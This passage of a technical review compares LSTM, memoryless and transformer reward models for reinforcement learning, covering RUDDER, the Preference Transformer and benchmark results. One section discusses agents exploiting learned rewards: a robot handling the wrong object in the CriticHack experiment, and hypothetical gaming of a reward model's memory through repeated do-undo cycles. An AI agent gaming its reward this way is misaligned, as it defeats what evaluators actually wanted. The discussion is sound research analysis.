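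They also wrote test trajectories by hand and followed the hidden state through each one. In the Charger task, for example, the agent charged for the best length of time in one trajectory, left too early in another and stayed too long in a third. The true charge was easy to read from the hidden state in all of them.

The reward model made a serious mistake on a test trajectory in the Key task. The agent went straight to the treasure without the key and stayed there. At first the model correctly gave no reward, but its hidden state gradually drifted into the "has key" group, and the model started giving reward.

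Early and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this. They ensured that half of the trajectories reached the treasure with the key, but included no category for long visits without it. In the data, a long stay in the treasure zone was therefore a sign that the agent had the key. They suggest adding the missing category.

The plot for the Key task did not show this problem, because the groups were cleanly separated. A plot shows where the hidden states usually are, but not whether the right events move the model from one to another. Designers can test this with hand-written trajectories, but only for mistakes they think of.

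Both checks are also harder outside a small experiment. Colouring the points requires the true hidden state, which nobody knows when the labels come from people. A larger LSTM may have hundreds of hidden values, and plotting them in two dimensions loses information. Early and colleagues inspected only the best of their ten models for each task, so the others may have had worse problems.

### Human labels and larger systems

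DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team ran the largest test with people. Their agents act in a simulated house, where a person gives instructions such as "put the tissue roll in the bathtub" or asks questions. Evaluators watched recorded five-minute episodes and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

The reward model uses a transformer to combine the image and text at each step, then passes the result to an LSTM. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into a number U, which estimates how well the episode has gone so far. Training compares two moments in the same episode using the Bradley–Terry formula. If the evaluator made only positive marks between them, U should be higher at the later moment, and if only negative marks, it should be lower. If the evaluator made no marks between them, training pushes the two values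 of U closer together.

The reward for a step is the change in U, as with the embedding-space LSTM. But training here uses predictions throughout the episode, so these changes should be much more reliable.

The agent has its own LSTM and doesn't receive the reward model's hidden state. After training on a mixture of imitation and the learned reward, it succeeded in 89% of live interactions with people. The Interactive Agents Team report this as both 92% and 93% of the human success rate. The agent did significantly better than an agent trained only by imitation, and about twice as well on a test of placing one object next to another.

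This shows that a recurrent reward model can work at a large scale with real human judgements, but the team didn't test a version without the LSTM, so it's unclear how much the LSTM contributed. Memory is plausibly useful, since the value of picking up a tissue roll depends on an earlier instruction. But the team warn that people tend to mark short-term progress, so the agent may avoid a step that looks like a mistake even when a longer-term goal requires it.

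Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a much smaller LSTM, with a hidden state of eight numbers. They showed people clips of simulated cars and trained one reward model on the preferences of cautious evaluators and another on those of aggressive ones. On a road with a parked car, compared with the original agent, the agent trained on aggressive preferences made 49.1% more lane changes within 40 metres of the car in front, and the one trained on cautious preferences made 6.7% more from further away.

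The agents therefore learned the intended styles, but this is weak evidence that memory helped. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their model with one that lacked an LSTM, and the distance to the next car at the moment of a lane change doesn't depend on history. A model without memory could learn the same preference if its input included this distance. More recent driving research still uses reward models without memory. For example, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) asks people which of two drives is more ethical and adds up rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

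Su and colleagues found that bonuses from their recurrent networks helped dialogue agents learn faster with both simulated and real users. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016), the same group trained the reward model on callers' ratings while the agent was learning. An LSTM reads each finished conversation in both directions and summarises it in 64 numbers. A second model, a Gaussian process, uses the summary to predict whether the caller was satisfied and estimate how certain that prediction is. The system requests a rating only when the prediction is uncertain, which considerably reduced the number of ratings needed.

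This design avoids most of the retraining problem. The LSTM learned to summarize conversations beforehand, by reconstructing 8,565 unlabelled ones, and then stayed fixed. Only the second model changed as ratings came in. But the LSTM can summarize a conversation only after it ends, so the agent can't use the summary while it is talking.

Robotics researchers have mostly taken a different approach to history. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) scores a robot's progress by comparing pairs of images, and gives scrubbing a test tube several times as an example of a task that needs more context. Its successor, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), also gives the model a selection of earlier images. R²VLM, however, works through long tasks in recurrent steps. It is one of the 114 robot reward models covered in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026).

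### Can agents exploit the memory?

An agent exploits a reward model when it finds behaviour that the model rewards but the evaluator wouldn't. There is good evidence that agents do this with learned rewards in general. Liang and colleagues describe the CriticHack experiment, in which training a robot on a fixed reward model increased both its success rate and how often it handled the wrong object. In their own tests of 27 models, the scores during a task followed how far the robot had got through its movements more closely than what it had achieved.

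No agent is reported to have exploited an LSTM reward model in the experiments described here. The closest case is the model's mistake in the Key task, where an agent could skip the key and wait in the treasure zone until the model started to give reward. Early and colleagues found this mistake with a hand-written trajectory, not in a trained agent's behaviour. Fetching the key takes only a few steps and earns the reward sooner, so the agent had little reason to wait. If the key were far away, waiting might be the better plan.

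Memory may make exploitation worse, though no experiment has tested this. If a model without memory overrates one state, the agent has to stay in that state or keep returning to it to benefit. An error in an LSTM's hidden state can last for the rest of the episode, so a single visit to the state that causes it could increase every later reward. An agent that receives the hidden state can also learn exactly which hidden-state values give the highest reward.

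Memory can also remove a safeguard against an agent gaining reward by repeatedly doing and undoing the same thing. In the DeepMind system, the rewards in an episode add up to the change in U from start to finish. If U depended only on the current state, an agent that picked up an object and put it back would gain nothing overall. With an LSTM, U can be higher afterwards because the history is different, so the agent might gain more reward by repeating the cycle.

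The team limited such risks by continuing to train the agent to imitate people. They also had to penalise changes in when the agent spoke. This may mean that the reward model was unreliable at judging the timing of speech, but they don't describe what went wrong without the penalty.

Labelling the trained agent's new behaviour is probably the best protection against it exploiting the reward model, because the new labels cover whatever it has learned to exploit. The Interactive Agents Team tried this on a tower-building task. They collected 55,000 episodes with the original agent, trained a reward model and a new agent, and then collected and labelled another 66,000 episodes with the new agent. The agent from the second round did better than the agent from the first round, and better than people on the same test.

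## Can an LSTM say which earlier step earned a late reward?

In the Key task, the reward depends on history, but an agent with the key receives it as soon as it reaches the treasure. In many other tasks, the reward for a step doesn't depend on earlier steps but arrives long after the step that earned it. For example, a courier who earns £3 per parcel might not receive Monday's money until Friday, but Monday's parcels don't change what Tuesday's are worth.

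### Late rewards and history-dependent rewards

*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) defines delay as a change in timing only. Each reward arrives k steps later, and any rewards still outstanding at the last step are added together and given then. With a delay of two steps, rewards of 1, 0, 2, 0 and 3 become 0, 0, 1, 0 and 5, and the return is 6 in both cases.

Changing when a reward arrives doesn't remove its dependence on history. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) uses an example much like Bacchus and colleagues' coffee robot. The robot has to remember the request whether the reward comes immediately or a week later.

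A task's rewards can be both history-dependent and delayed. In Charger, for example, the reward for each step depends on the charge, and the evaluator gives the episode its score, such as 33.6, only after step 100. Methods for delayed rewards are therefore relevant to any reward model trained on whole trajectories.

Delayed rewards make learning slow. A method like DQN, which updates each value from the value of the next state, must pass information about a late reward back through every step in between. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong estimate grows exponentially with the delay. The main alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, averages the returns that follow an action. This avoids passing values back, but the average includes noise from everything else in the episode.

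### Rewarding changes in the prediction

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains an LSTM to predict the return of the whole episode after every step. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction:

reward for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

The prediction before the first step counts as 0. The embedding-space LSTM uses the same subtraction but learns only from its last prediction, whereas RUDDER also trains the earlier ones. In RUDDER's version for Atari games, the loss gives a weight of 1 to the squared error of the last prediction and 0.1 to the average squared error over all steps.

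Suppose an agent can earn 10 by picking up a key and unlocking a door, and the reward arrives at the end of a five-step episode. It succeeds in one episode and breaks the key in the lock in another:

| Step | Prediction (success) | Reward | Prediction (broken key) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Pick up the key | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3. Walk | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 4. Unlock the door or break the key | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
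| 5. Wait | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correction after the last step | | 1 | | −0.5 |
| Total | | 10 | | 0 |

In the successful episode, the rewards for the five steps add up to 9, which is the last prediction, because the earlier predictions cancel out as in the embedding-space LSTM. The true return is 10, so RUDDER adds the missing 1 as an extra reward after the last step.

The first step's reward of 2 is the LSTM's predicted return for an average episode. Picking up the key gets 4 even in the episode that fails, because it improved the agent's chances of success, and the step that ruined those chances gets −5.5. The agent can therefore learn a useful action from an episode with a return of 0.

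RUDDER's rewards measure how much a step changed the expected return, which may differ from what the evaluator valued at that moment. In the Charger task, the true reward for charging is 0, but RUDDER would give a positive reward for charging that raised the expected return. When only whole trajectories are labelled, the return can be divided among the steps in many ways. Apart from the fixed amount at the first step, RUDDER uses the division in which φ is the return still to come. This division depends on the agent's current behaviour. If the agent hardly ever finds the door, picking up the key barely raises the expected return, so the LSTM has to keep learning as the agent improves.

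### Why the best behaviour stays the same

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. The theorem has three conditions:

- The new rewards add up to the original return in every episode, or at least do so on average for each sequence of states and actions.
- The environment is otherwise unchanged, so the same actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities.
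- The agent maximises the plain sum of rewards, without discounting, over episodes that end.

The proof uses the same argument as for changes in φ. Each trajectory's return and probability are unchanged, so every policy's expected return is unchanged too.

The LSTM doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold, because the correction makes up for its errors. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. Bad predictions can slow learning, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that learning may settle on a suboptimal policy.

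The correction also requires the true return of every episode. A game provides this automatically, but an evaluator who labelled 5,000 trajectories hasn't labelled the thousands of new ones the agent produces during training. Without those labels, the LSTM's predictions can't be corrected, and the agent maximises the predicted return instead of the true one.

The ideal redistribution leaves no expected reward for later steps. Let q(s, a) be the expected original return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the average reward for a step must then equal

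q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The agent can now choose between actions by comparing their average immediate rewards, without estimating what happens later. At step 4 in the example, it only has to compare 3 with −5.5. However, removing the delay generally makes the reward non-Markovian, because it now depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones.

### Why RUDDER uses an LSTM

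A feedforward network, which has no memory, could also predict the return from each state, and the differences between its predictions could serve as rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give three reasons to expect an LSTM to do better.

An LSTM's prediction changes only when the network stores something, and it learns to store only events that are strong evidence of a change in the return. A step therefore receives no reward by default. A feedforward network makes a new prediction from every state, and small errors in these predictions become false rewards.

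Second, once an LSTM has recorded that the agent picked up the key, it can use this fact in every later prediction, which tends to make those predictions more accurate.

Third, an LSTM's consecutive predictions rely on the same stored information, so their errors tend to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. If both are 1.5 too high, their difference is correct. But if a feedforward network's prediction is 1.5 too high at one step and 1 too low at the next, the second step receives a false penalty of 2.5.

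These arguments are plausible, but the main experiments don't include a version of RUDDER with a feedforward network. The first argument also requires a cell that holds its value. If a forget gate lets the value leak, the prediction drifts and steps get reward even when nothing has happened.

The project began about four years before the paper, and its first attempt, an LSTM that estimated values in the usual way, failed. Early in an episode, the return is too uncertain for the LSTM to predict well. Predictions near the end are easier, and training on their errors leads the network to store important events from the beginning. The prediction then jumps when such an event occurs, and this jump can guide the agent even while the predictions are still poor.

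### When later states hide the cause

If the state shows whether the agent has the key, the LSTM can predict the return from the last state alone. Its prediction then doesn't need to change when the agent picks up the key, so that step may receive no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

To solve this, they give the LSTM the changes between consecutive states instead of the states. The change in the key bit is 1 when the agent picks up the key and 0 at every other step, so the network has to store the event to predict the return. Early and colleagues' Key task doesn't have this problem, because its state never shows the key.

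For Atari games, the input is the current frame and the difference between two consecutive frames. The current frame can still show what happened earlier, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues found explaining away in one game, Double Dunk.

The LSTM also has no forget gate, so the cell keeps everything it stores, and no output gate, so the prediction can't change just because that gate has opened or closed. In the Atari version, the input gates start almost shut, with a bias of about −5 that gives a gate value of about 0.007, so an untrained network stores almost nothing.

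### Three small tasks and 52 Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks, with 100 trials for each setting:

- In Grid World, the agent can run away from a bomb for small immediate rewards, or defuse it first for a 50% chance of a large reward at the end.
- In The Choice, only the first decision matters, and random later events add noise to the return.
- In Trace-Back, the best first two moves cost 50 immediately and earn 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 immediately.

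RUDDER learned significantly faster than every other method on all three tasks. In Trace-Back, its two versions needed about 700 to 1,000 episodes on average when the reward was delayed by 6 steps, and about 1,050 to 1,160 when it was delayed by 20. Q(λ), a standard method that passes rewards back over several steps at once, needed about 14,700 episodes with the shorter delay and about 187,000 with the longer one.

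The Trace-Back comparison also included methods that keep the late reward and add bonuses to it, as Su and colleagues did for dialogue systems. The bonuses came from RUDDER's redistribution, but the best of these methods still needed about 4,000 episodes with the shorter delay and 36,000 with the longer one. In this task, using the LSTM's predictions to replace the late reward worked much better than adding them to it.

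These differences are large, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the weaknesses of the other methods. The Atari games are a more independent test. On these, they compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard way to train agents, with and without RUDDER. They trained both versions on 200 million frames per game, with three runs each and the same exploration method, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the new rewards.

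The agent combined the original and redistributed rewards, and gave more weight to the redistributed ones when the LSTM's final prediction was more accurate. It gave them no weight if this prediction was off by at least a fifth of the largest return seen so far.

RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and the baseline in 23. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, since a fair coin gives at least 29 heads in 52 tosses about a quarter of the time. RUDDER also learned faster in 32 games, compared with 20 for the baseline. The differences in some games were large:

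| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected the first four games because high scores in them depend on delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, the score comes only at the end of a turn, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. The figure for Solaris, where RUDDER scored three times as high as the baseline, overstates the gain because the baseline's score fell late in training. Averaged over the whole of training, RUDDER's score was 38% higher.

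The RUDDER paper attributes most of the failures to the LSTM, which learned slowly in Breakout, gave false rewards in Hero and overfitted to the first levels of Qbert. RUDDER also can't redistribute a reward the agent never finds, and both agents scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for requiring a lot of exploration.

### Long episodes and immediate rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues say their LSTM has problems with very long sequences. An Atari episode can last up to 108,000 frames, so they trained it on pieces of 512 steps and cut off the gradient every 128 steps. They treated each piece as a new episode and used the agent's own value estimate in place of the rewards that come after it. If the agent does something useful 2,000 steps before the reward, no piece contains both the action and the reward. Credit for the action then depends on the value estimate, the kind of estimate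 RUDDER was supposed to replace.

RUDDER may also do harm when rewards aren't delayed. Training the LSTM takes extra time, and its errors can add false rewards to a task that ordinary methods already handle well.

### Replacing the LSTM

An LSTM usually needs many examples, so *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins share. The method turns several successful demonstrations into sequences of events, such as collecting a log or making a tool, and aligns them to find the events they have in common. It then scores how well a new episode matches this pattern so far, and the reward for a step is the change in the score.

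The Align-RUDDER paper compares alignment with an LSTM on a simple task with a key and a chest, using 2, 5 or 10 training episodes. A method detected an important event if it gave that step a higher reward than the episode's average. Alignment detected 96% of these events on average, and the LSTM detected 46%. Align-RUDDER, which uses alignment, learned to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft from ten demonstrations, but succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts.

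Alignment works only if the demonstrations follow a similar strategy and contain few kinds of event, ideally about 20. It works poorly when evaluators give high scores to very different trajectories.

Patil and colleagues point out that RUDDER's theory also covers other recurrent networks and attention, and they cite a version by Widrich and colleagues (2021) that uses modern Hopfield networks, which retrieve stored patterns similar to the current input. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer to predict the return and computes step rewards from the transformer's attention mechanism. These rewards don't have to add up to the return, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

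*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models. A reward model scores a finished answer, and each token (a word or part of a word) receives a share of the score proportional to the model's attention to it. Attention weights are never negative, so every share has the same sign as the score. A mistaken token with a weight of 0.3 in an answer that scores 10 still earns 3. RUDDER, by contrast, can give a negative reward to a mistake in a good episode. Kim and colleagues instead use attention with preference labels, which the next section covers.

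### Dropping the memory

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, use a small feedforward network instead of a sequence model. The network predicts a reward for each state and action, and they train it so that these rewards add up to the return, as in the standard reward model without memory. To save computation in episodes of 1,000 steps, they add up the predicted rewards for only 64 randomly chosen steps and multiply by 1,000/64. If the 64 rewards add up to 32, for example, the predicted return is 500.

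Random sampling also favours rewards that vary little within an episode, because the estimate then depends less on which steps the program samples. This effect seems to help, since a version without it did worse in most environments.

The method from Ren and colleagues generally did better than RUDDER on simulated walking and running tasks where the return arrives only at the end, with 30 runs per method. They argue that predicting the return far in advance is difficult, and that RUDDER needs fresh data from the current policy, while their method can reuse old data.

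But the original rewards in these tasks depend only on the current state and action, so delay was the only problem to solve. In the Key task, the same network would fail because it has no memory. Replacing it with an LSTM would lose most of the saving from skipping steps, because the LSTM has to read those steps to update its hidden state.

### Returns that aren't simple sums

Sometimes an action has several effects that arrive at different times. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) studies rewards that arrive in pieces over many later steps. The agent sees only the sum of the pieces that arrive together, which makes it harder to tell how much each action earned.

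Other returns, such as scores that follow the peak-end rule, can't be written as a sum of fixed rewards for single steps. Ren and colleagues assume that the return is at least approximately such a sum, and leave other ways of combining rewards to future work. RUDDER's subtraction doesn't need this assumption, because the changes in the prediction add up to the last prediction whatever the evaluator's score measures.

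### A comparison from October 2026

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) uses RUDDER as a baseline for a method that looks directly for the decisions that matter. The test is based on the RUDDER paper's example of deciding whether a watch is worth repairing. The agent sees one of four brands, decides at the first step whether to repair the watch, and learns the sale price and delivery costs 50 steps later.

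Given the paper's prices and costs, repairing earns an average of 3.5 for two of the brands and loses an average of 1.5 for the other two. Just one source of randomness in the delivery costs has a standard deviation of about 11, so the agent needs many episodes to learn which brands are worth repairing.

Selvakumar's method tests which parts of the state change in response to the agent's actions. It then records the average return for each choice at the steps where such a change begins. Over 20 runs each, it took a mean of 1,532.3 episodes (standard deviation 1,428.0) to reach 95% correct decisions, while RUDDER took 3,327.1 (standard deviation 2,010.9). The difference was statistically significant, and both methods reached 95% in every run.

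The task suits the new method particularly well because it involves one decision and a state of five numbers that the agent can observe directly. The method's speed may also reflect its schedule more than the task's difficulty. Nineteen of its 20 runs finished after 1,196 to 1,221 episodes. The method tries each choice at least 60 times, which takes about 480 episodes for four brands, and the 95% target is an average over the last 750 episodes.

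## Is attention better than an LSTM for this?

An LSTM compresses the history so far into a vector of fixed size. Attention, the mechanism behind transformers, keeps a record of every earlier step and looks up the relevant ones each time it computes a reward. In two direct comparisons on human preferences, transformer reward models led to better agents than LSTMs on most tasks. But the reasons are unclear, and a well-tuned model without memory has often done as well as a transformer. In theory, recurrent networks are better suited to rewards that depend on a long chain of changes.

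### Looking up earlier steps

An attention layer turns the features of each step i into two vectors: kᵢ, which it uses for matching, and vᵢ, which holds the information to pass on. (Papers call kᵢ a key, which has nothing to do with the key in the Key task.) It also turns the current step t into a query, qₜ. It then computes

weight of step i = exp(qₜ · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ)

output for step t = Σᵢ (weight of step i) × vᵢ

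The product qₜ · kᵢ measures how relevant step i is to step t. In causal attention, both sums cover only the steps up to t, so the output cannot depend on future steps. A transformer stacks several of these layers with ordinary layers in between.

A single attention calculation can solve the Key task. Suppose steps in the key zone score 10 and have a value of 1, while all other steps score 0 and have a value of 0. If the agent never visits the key zone, the output is 0. If it spends one step there, the output depends on the number of steps so far:

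| Steps so far | Output with the key |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 |
| 10,000 | 0.688 |
| 100,000 | 0.181 |

The signal fades because all the other steps share the remaining attention weight. How much it fades depends on the total number of steps, not on how long ago the agent collected the key.

Attention also helps with training. In an untrained attention layer, each of 100 steps gets a weight of roughly 0.01, so about 1% of the error signal reaches the value vector of the step that matters, however early it was. In an LSTM, the signal shrinks with distance unless the forget gate stays almost fully open.

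Totals are harder for attention because it computes averages. In the Charger task, a layer that weights all steps equally can output the fraction of steps spent charging. After 47 charging steps, this fraction is 0.67 at step 70 and 0.52 at step 90, although the charge is 0.94 both times. To recover the total, a later layer has to multiply the fraction by the number of steps so far. Transformers usually get the step number from a position vector added to each step's features.

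### The Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues trained the Preference Transformer on comparisons between segments of 100 steps, or about three seconds of video. It scores a segment as follows:

1. It turns each state and each action into 256 numbers and adds a position vector.
2. A causal attention layer combines each step with the steps before it. The result for step t is a vector xₜ.
3. A linear formula turns xₜ into a reward rₜ, which can therefore depend on history.
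4. A second attention layer, which can look both backwards and forwards, computes an importance weight wₜ for each step.
5. The score of the segment is Σ wₜrₜ. The Bradley–Terry formula compares the scores of two segments.

In the second layer, every step distributes a total weight of 1 over the whole segment. The importance of a step is the average weight it receives. For example, if the steps of a three-step segment assign weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 to the last step, its importance is 0.7. Kim and colleagues added these weights because people react strongly to remarkable moments, as in the peak-end rule.

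In one example, a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") has to find its way through a maze. The importance weight rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal in a successful segment and when it flipped over in a failed one. The reward, by contrast, rose as the ant got closer to the goal and stayed low while it struggled in a corner.

The reward the agent receives at each step is rₜ, without the importance weight wₜ, so the agent can learn to prefer a different trajectory from the one the evaluator would choose. Suppose trajectory A has rewards of 5 and 1, trajectory B has rewards of 1 and 4, and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 in both. The weighted sums are 1.8 for A and 3.4 for B, so the model predicts that the evaluator prefers B with a probability of 83%. But the agent maximizes the unweighted sum, which is 6 for A and 5 for B, so it learns to produce A.

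This is an advantage if the weights describe a bias that the designer wants to remove, but it is a mistake if the evaluator has good reasons to care more about the second step. An LSTM reward model that sums its rewards avoids this problem, because the agent maximises the same sum that the model used to predict the evaluator's choices.

### The comparison on human preferences

Kim and colleagues compared their model with a memoryless network and the skip-connection LSTM. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of segments per task themselves and trained all three models on the same labels.

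The agents learned offline, from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. The reward model assigned a reward to every recorded step, and a standard algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), then learned a policy from the labelled data. The tasks fell into three groups: AntMaze (the maze with the ant), locomotion (simulated robots hop or walk), and manipulation (a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can).

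For AntMaze and locomotion, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. For manipulation, the score is the success rate in per cent. These are the averages over eight runs:

| Tasks | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Manipulation | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

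The Preference Transformer had the highest average of the three learned models in every group, and on AntMaze it scored twice as high as the LSTM. In the hardest maze, the LSTM's agents scored 0 in all eight runs, while the transformer's scored 19.63.

The transformer's lead on locomotion comes entirely from the hopping robot. On both walking tasks, the LSTM scored slightly higher than the transformer (77.00 against 71.27, and 110.39 against 110.13). The hopping results also varied a lot between runs. On one of the two hopping tasks, the LSTM scored 57.88 with a standard deviation of 40.63.

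### Does the gap come from attention?

The models handled history differently, but the transformer also had importance weights, which the LSTM lacked. Kim and colleagues didn't test a transformer without the weights or an LSTM with them.

The transformer was also much larger. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) lists the number of parameters for each complete method. Subtracting the parts that all the methods share leaves about 2.7 million parameters for the transformer reward model, 230,000 for the LSTM and 70,000 for the model without memory.

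A later paper, *PrefMMT* (2024), provides indirect evidence that the importance weights aren't the main reason for the gap. Its transformer processes states and actions separately before combining them, and adds up its rewards without a separate layer for importance weights. When the researchers removed the layers that combine states and actions, the model scored 37.8 on AntMaze, close to the Preference Transformer's 41.1 in the same experiment and far above the LSTM's 9.4. It scored 37.9 when they removed the separate processing instead, and 56.4 with both parts in place.

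These tasks also probably don't need memory. Agents trained on the hand-written rewards did best on average in all three groups, and those rewards depend only on the current state and action. The evaluators' judgements may have depended partly on history, since their instructions told them to mark down an ant that wandered. But the instructions mostly concerned things like falling over or moving in the wrong direction, which are visible in the ant's current position and speed.

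Kim and colleagues also trained the models on synthetic labels, which a program produced by adding up the hand-written rewards. Here memory can't be necessary, because the labels don't depend on history:

| Tasks | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 |
| Locomotion | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 |
| Manipulation | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 |

The transformer still had a clear lead on AntMaze, so at least part of its advantage there must come from something other than better memory of what the evaluator cared about. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model with access to history produces rewards that are easier for an agent to learn from, even when the labels don't depend on history. The LSTM did best on locomotion.

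### What the policies could see

In the main comparison, the policies received only the current state. The experiment therefore tests the rewards without the second half of Early and colleagues' method, which also gives the agent the LSTM's hidden state. As the Key task shows, an agent that sees only the current state usually can't make good use of a history-dependent reward.

Kim and colleagues also tested giving the agent the predicted reward from the previous step, which made both models worse. The transformer scored 37.79 on AntMaze and 76.91 on locomotion, and the LSTM scored 19.96 and 51.92. Kim and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm's settings, which its designers had tuned for agents without history, no longer suited the task.

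The previous reward is also a poor substitute for the hidden state. In the Key task, it is 0 everywhere outside the treasure zone, so it doesn't show whether the agent has the key.

Early and colleagues preferred LSTMs partly because attention has no hidden state to carry forward. Giving the agent xₜ, the vector the transformer uses to compute the reward, wouldn't solve this, because xₜ isn't enough to predict later rewards. The transformer computes xₜ₊₁ using its record of all the earlier steps.

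Suppose an agent with the key is halfway to the treasure. The correct reward is 0 with or without the key, so the transformer can predict it without looking up the key, and xₜ may contain nothing about the key. If so, the agent can't tell which way to go. An LSTM has to carry this information at every step because it can't look it up later.

This is an advantage for the LSTM when the agent also needs the memory. A designer could instead give the agent its own attention layers and the full history, but the agent would then have to learn from its own rewards what to look up.

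The clearest case for memory in Kim and colleagues' experiments is a task in which the hopping robot learns to do two backflips in one jump. A reward model for this has to track how many times the robot has rotated. The robot learned the task with a transformer reward model trained on 300 human comparisons, collected in three rounds. According to their project page, a robot trained with a memoryless reward model struggled to land, even with the same number of comparisons. They didn't try the LSTM here, so the result is better evidence for memory than for attention specifically.

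### Later comparisons

Researchers have since repeated parts of the comparison with different settings, labels and tasks. Hejna and Sadigh retrained the model without memory on Kim and colleagues' labels for locomotion and manipulation. They tuned its training carefully and also trained it on shorter pieces of each segment. They copied the original scores for the LSTM and the transformer.

*PrefMMT* reports new runs of all three models, with 100 human comparisons per task. The labels for AntMaze and locomotion came from Kim and colleagues, while those for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, were new.

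Two other papers compared a transformer with a memoryless model but not with an LSTM. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) used new comparisons labelled by about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used synthetic labels on newly collected Meta-World data.

| Paper | Tasks | No memory | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
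| Hejna and Sadigh | Locomotion and manipulation | 83.7 | 69.8 (copied) | 79.2 (copied) |
| *PrefMMT* | AntMaze | 17.3 | 9.4 | 41.1 |
| *PrefMMT* | Locomotion | 69.5 | 66.9 | 83.0 |
| *PrefMMT* | Meta-World | 63.3 | 62.4 | 62.3 |
| *Uni-RLHF* | AntMaze | 55.9 | Not tested | 56.1 |
| *Uni-RLHF* | Locomotion | 73.3 | Not tested | 69.1 |
| *Listwise Reward Estimation* | Meta-World, 500 labels | 40.4 | Not tested | 40.9 |

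The transformer column shows results for the Preference Transformer or a similar design, not the new model from *PrefMMT*. The *Uni-RLHF* figures are for agents trained with IQL.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model without memory averaged 67.6 on the eight tasks that Hejna and Sadigh used. After tuning, it averaged 83.7, which is higher than the transformer's average. On one hopping task, its score rose from 11.56 to 70.20. This shows that training settings alone can produce differences of this size. It doesn't show that having no memory is better, because neither the LSTM nor the transformer was tuned in the same way.

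The AntMaze result also depends on the labels or the code. On Kim and colleagues' four mazes, the memoryless model in *Uni-RLHF* averaged 51.7 and the transformer averaged 51.1. The original scores were 20.16 and 49.35, so almost all of the change was in the memoryless model's score.

The learning algorithm also affects the results. When the *Uni-RLHF* team replaced IQL with conservative Q-learning, another common method, the transformer scored 50.1 on AntMaze and the model without memory scored 37.1. The team concluded that the transformer was more stable and better on average.

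On the new Meta-World data, the transformer raised the success rate on one task from 51% to 82% but lowered it on another from 80% to 43%. Changing how the labels were collected and used had a much larger effect than attention. The researchers placed segments in ranked lists instead of comparing unrelated pairs, and changed the formula that turns scores into preferences. With 500 labels, these changes raised the average success rate of the model without memory to 74.8%.

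They collected new data because a high score on the older benchmark, which includes AntMaze and the locomotion tasks, is weak evidence of a good reward model. Offline algorithms usually keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so an agent can score well by imitating good recordings even when its rewards are wrong.

Of these papers, only *PrefMMT* ran the LSTM again. The LSTM did worse than the model without memory in all three groups. *PrefMMT* attributes this to the LSTM's difficulty with complex, long-range dependencies, but distance alone probably doesn't explain it, because the navigation episodes of Early and colleagues also lasted 100 steps and their LSTMs learned those tasks well from 5,000 labels. With only 100 comparisons, an LSTM may have too little data to learn what to store, or it may need different training settings. Varying the number of labels and tuning all three models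 equally would help to settle this.

### Cost

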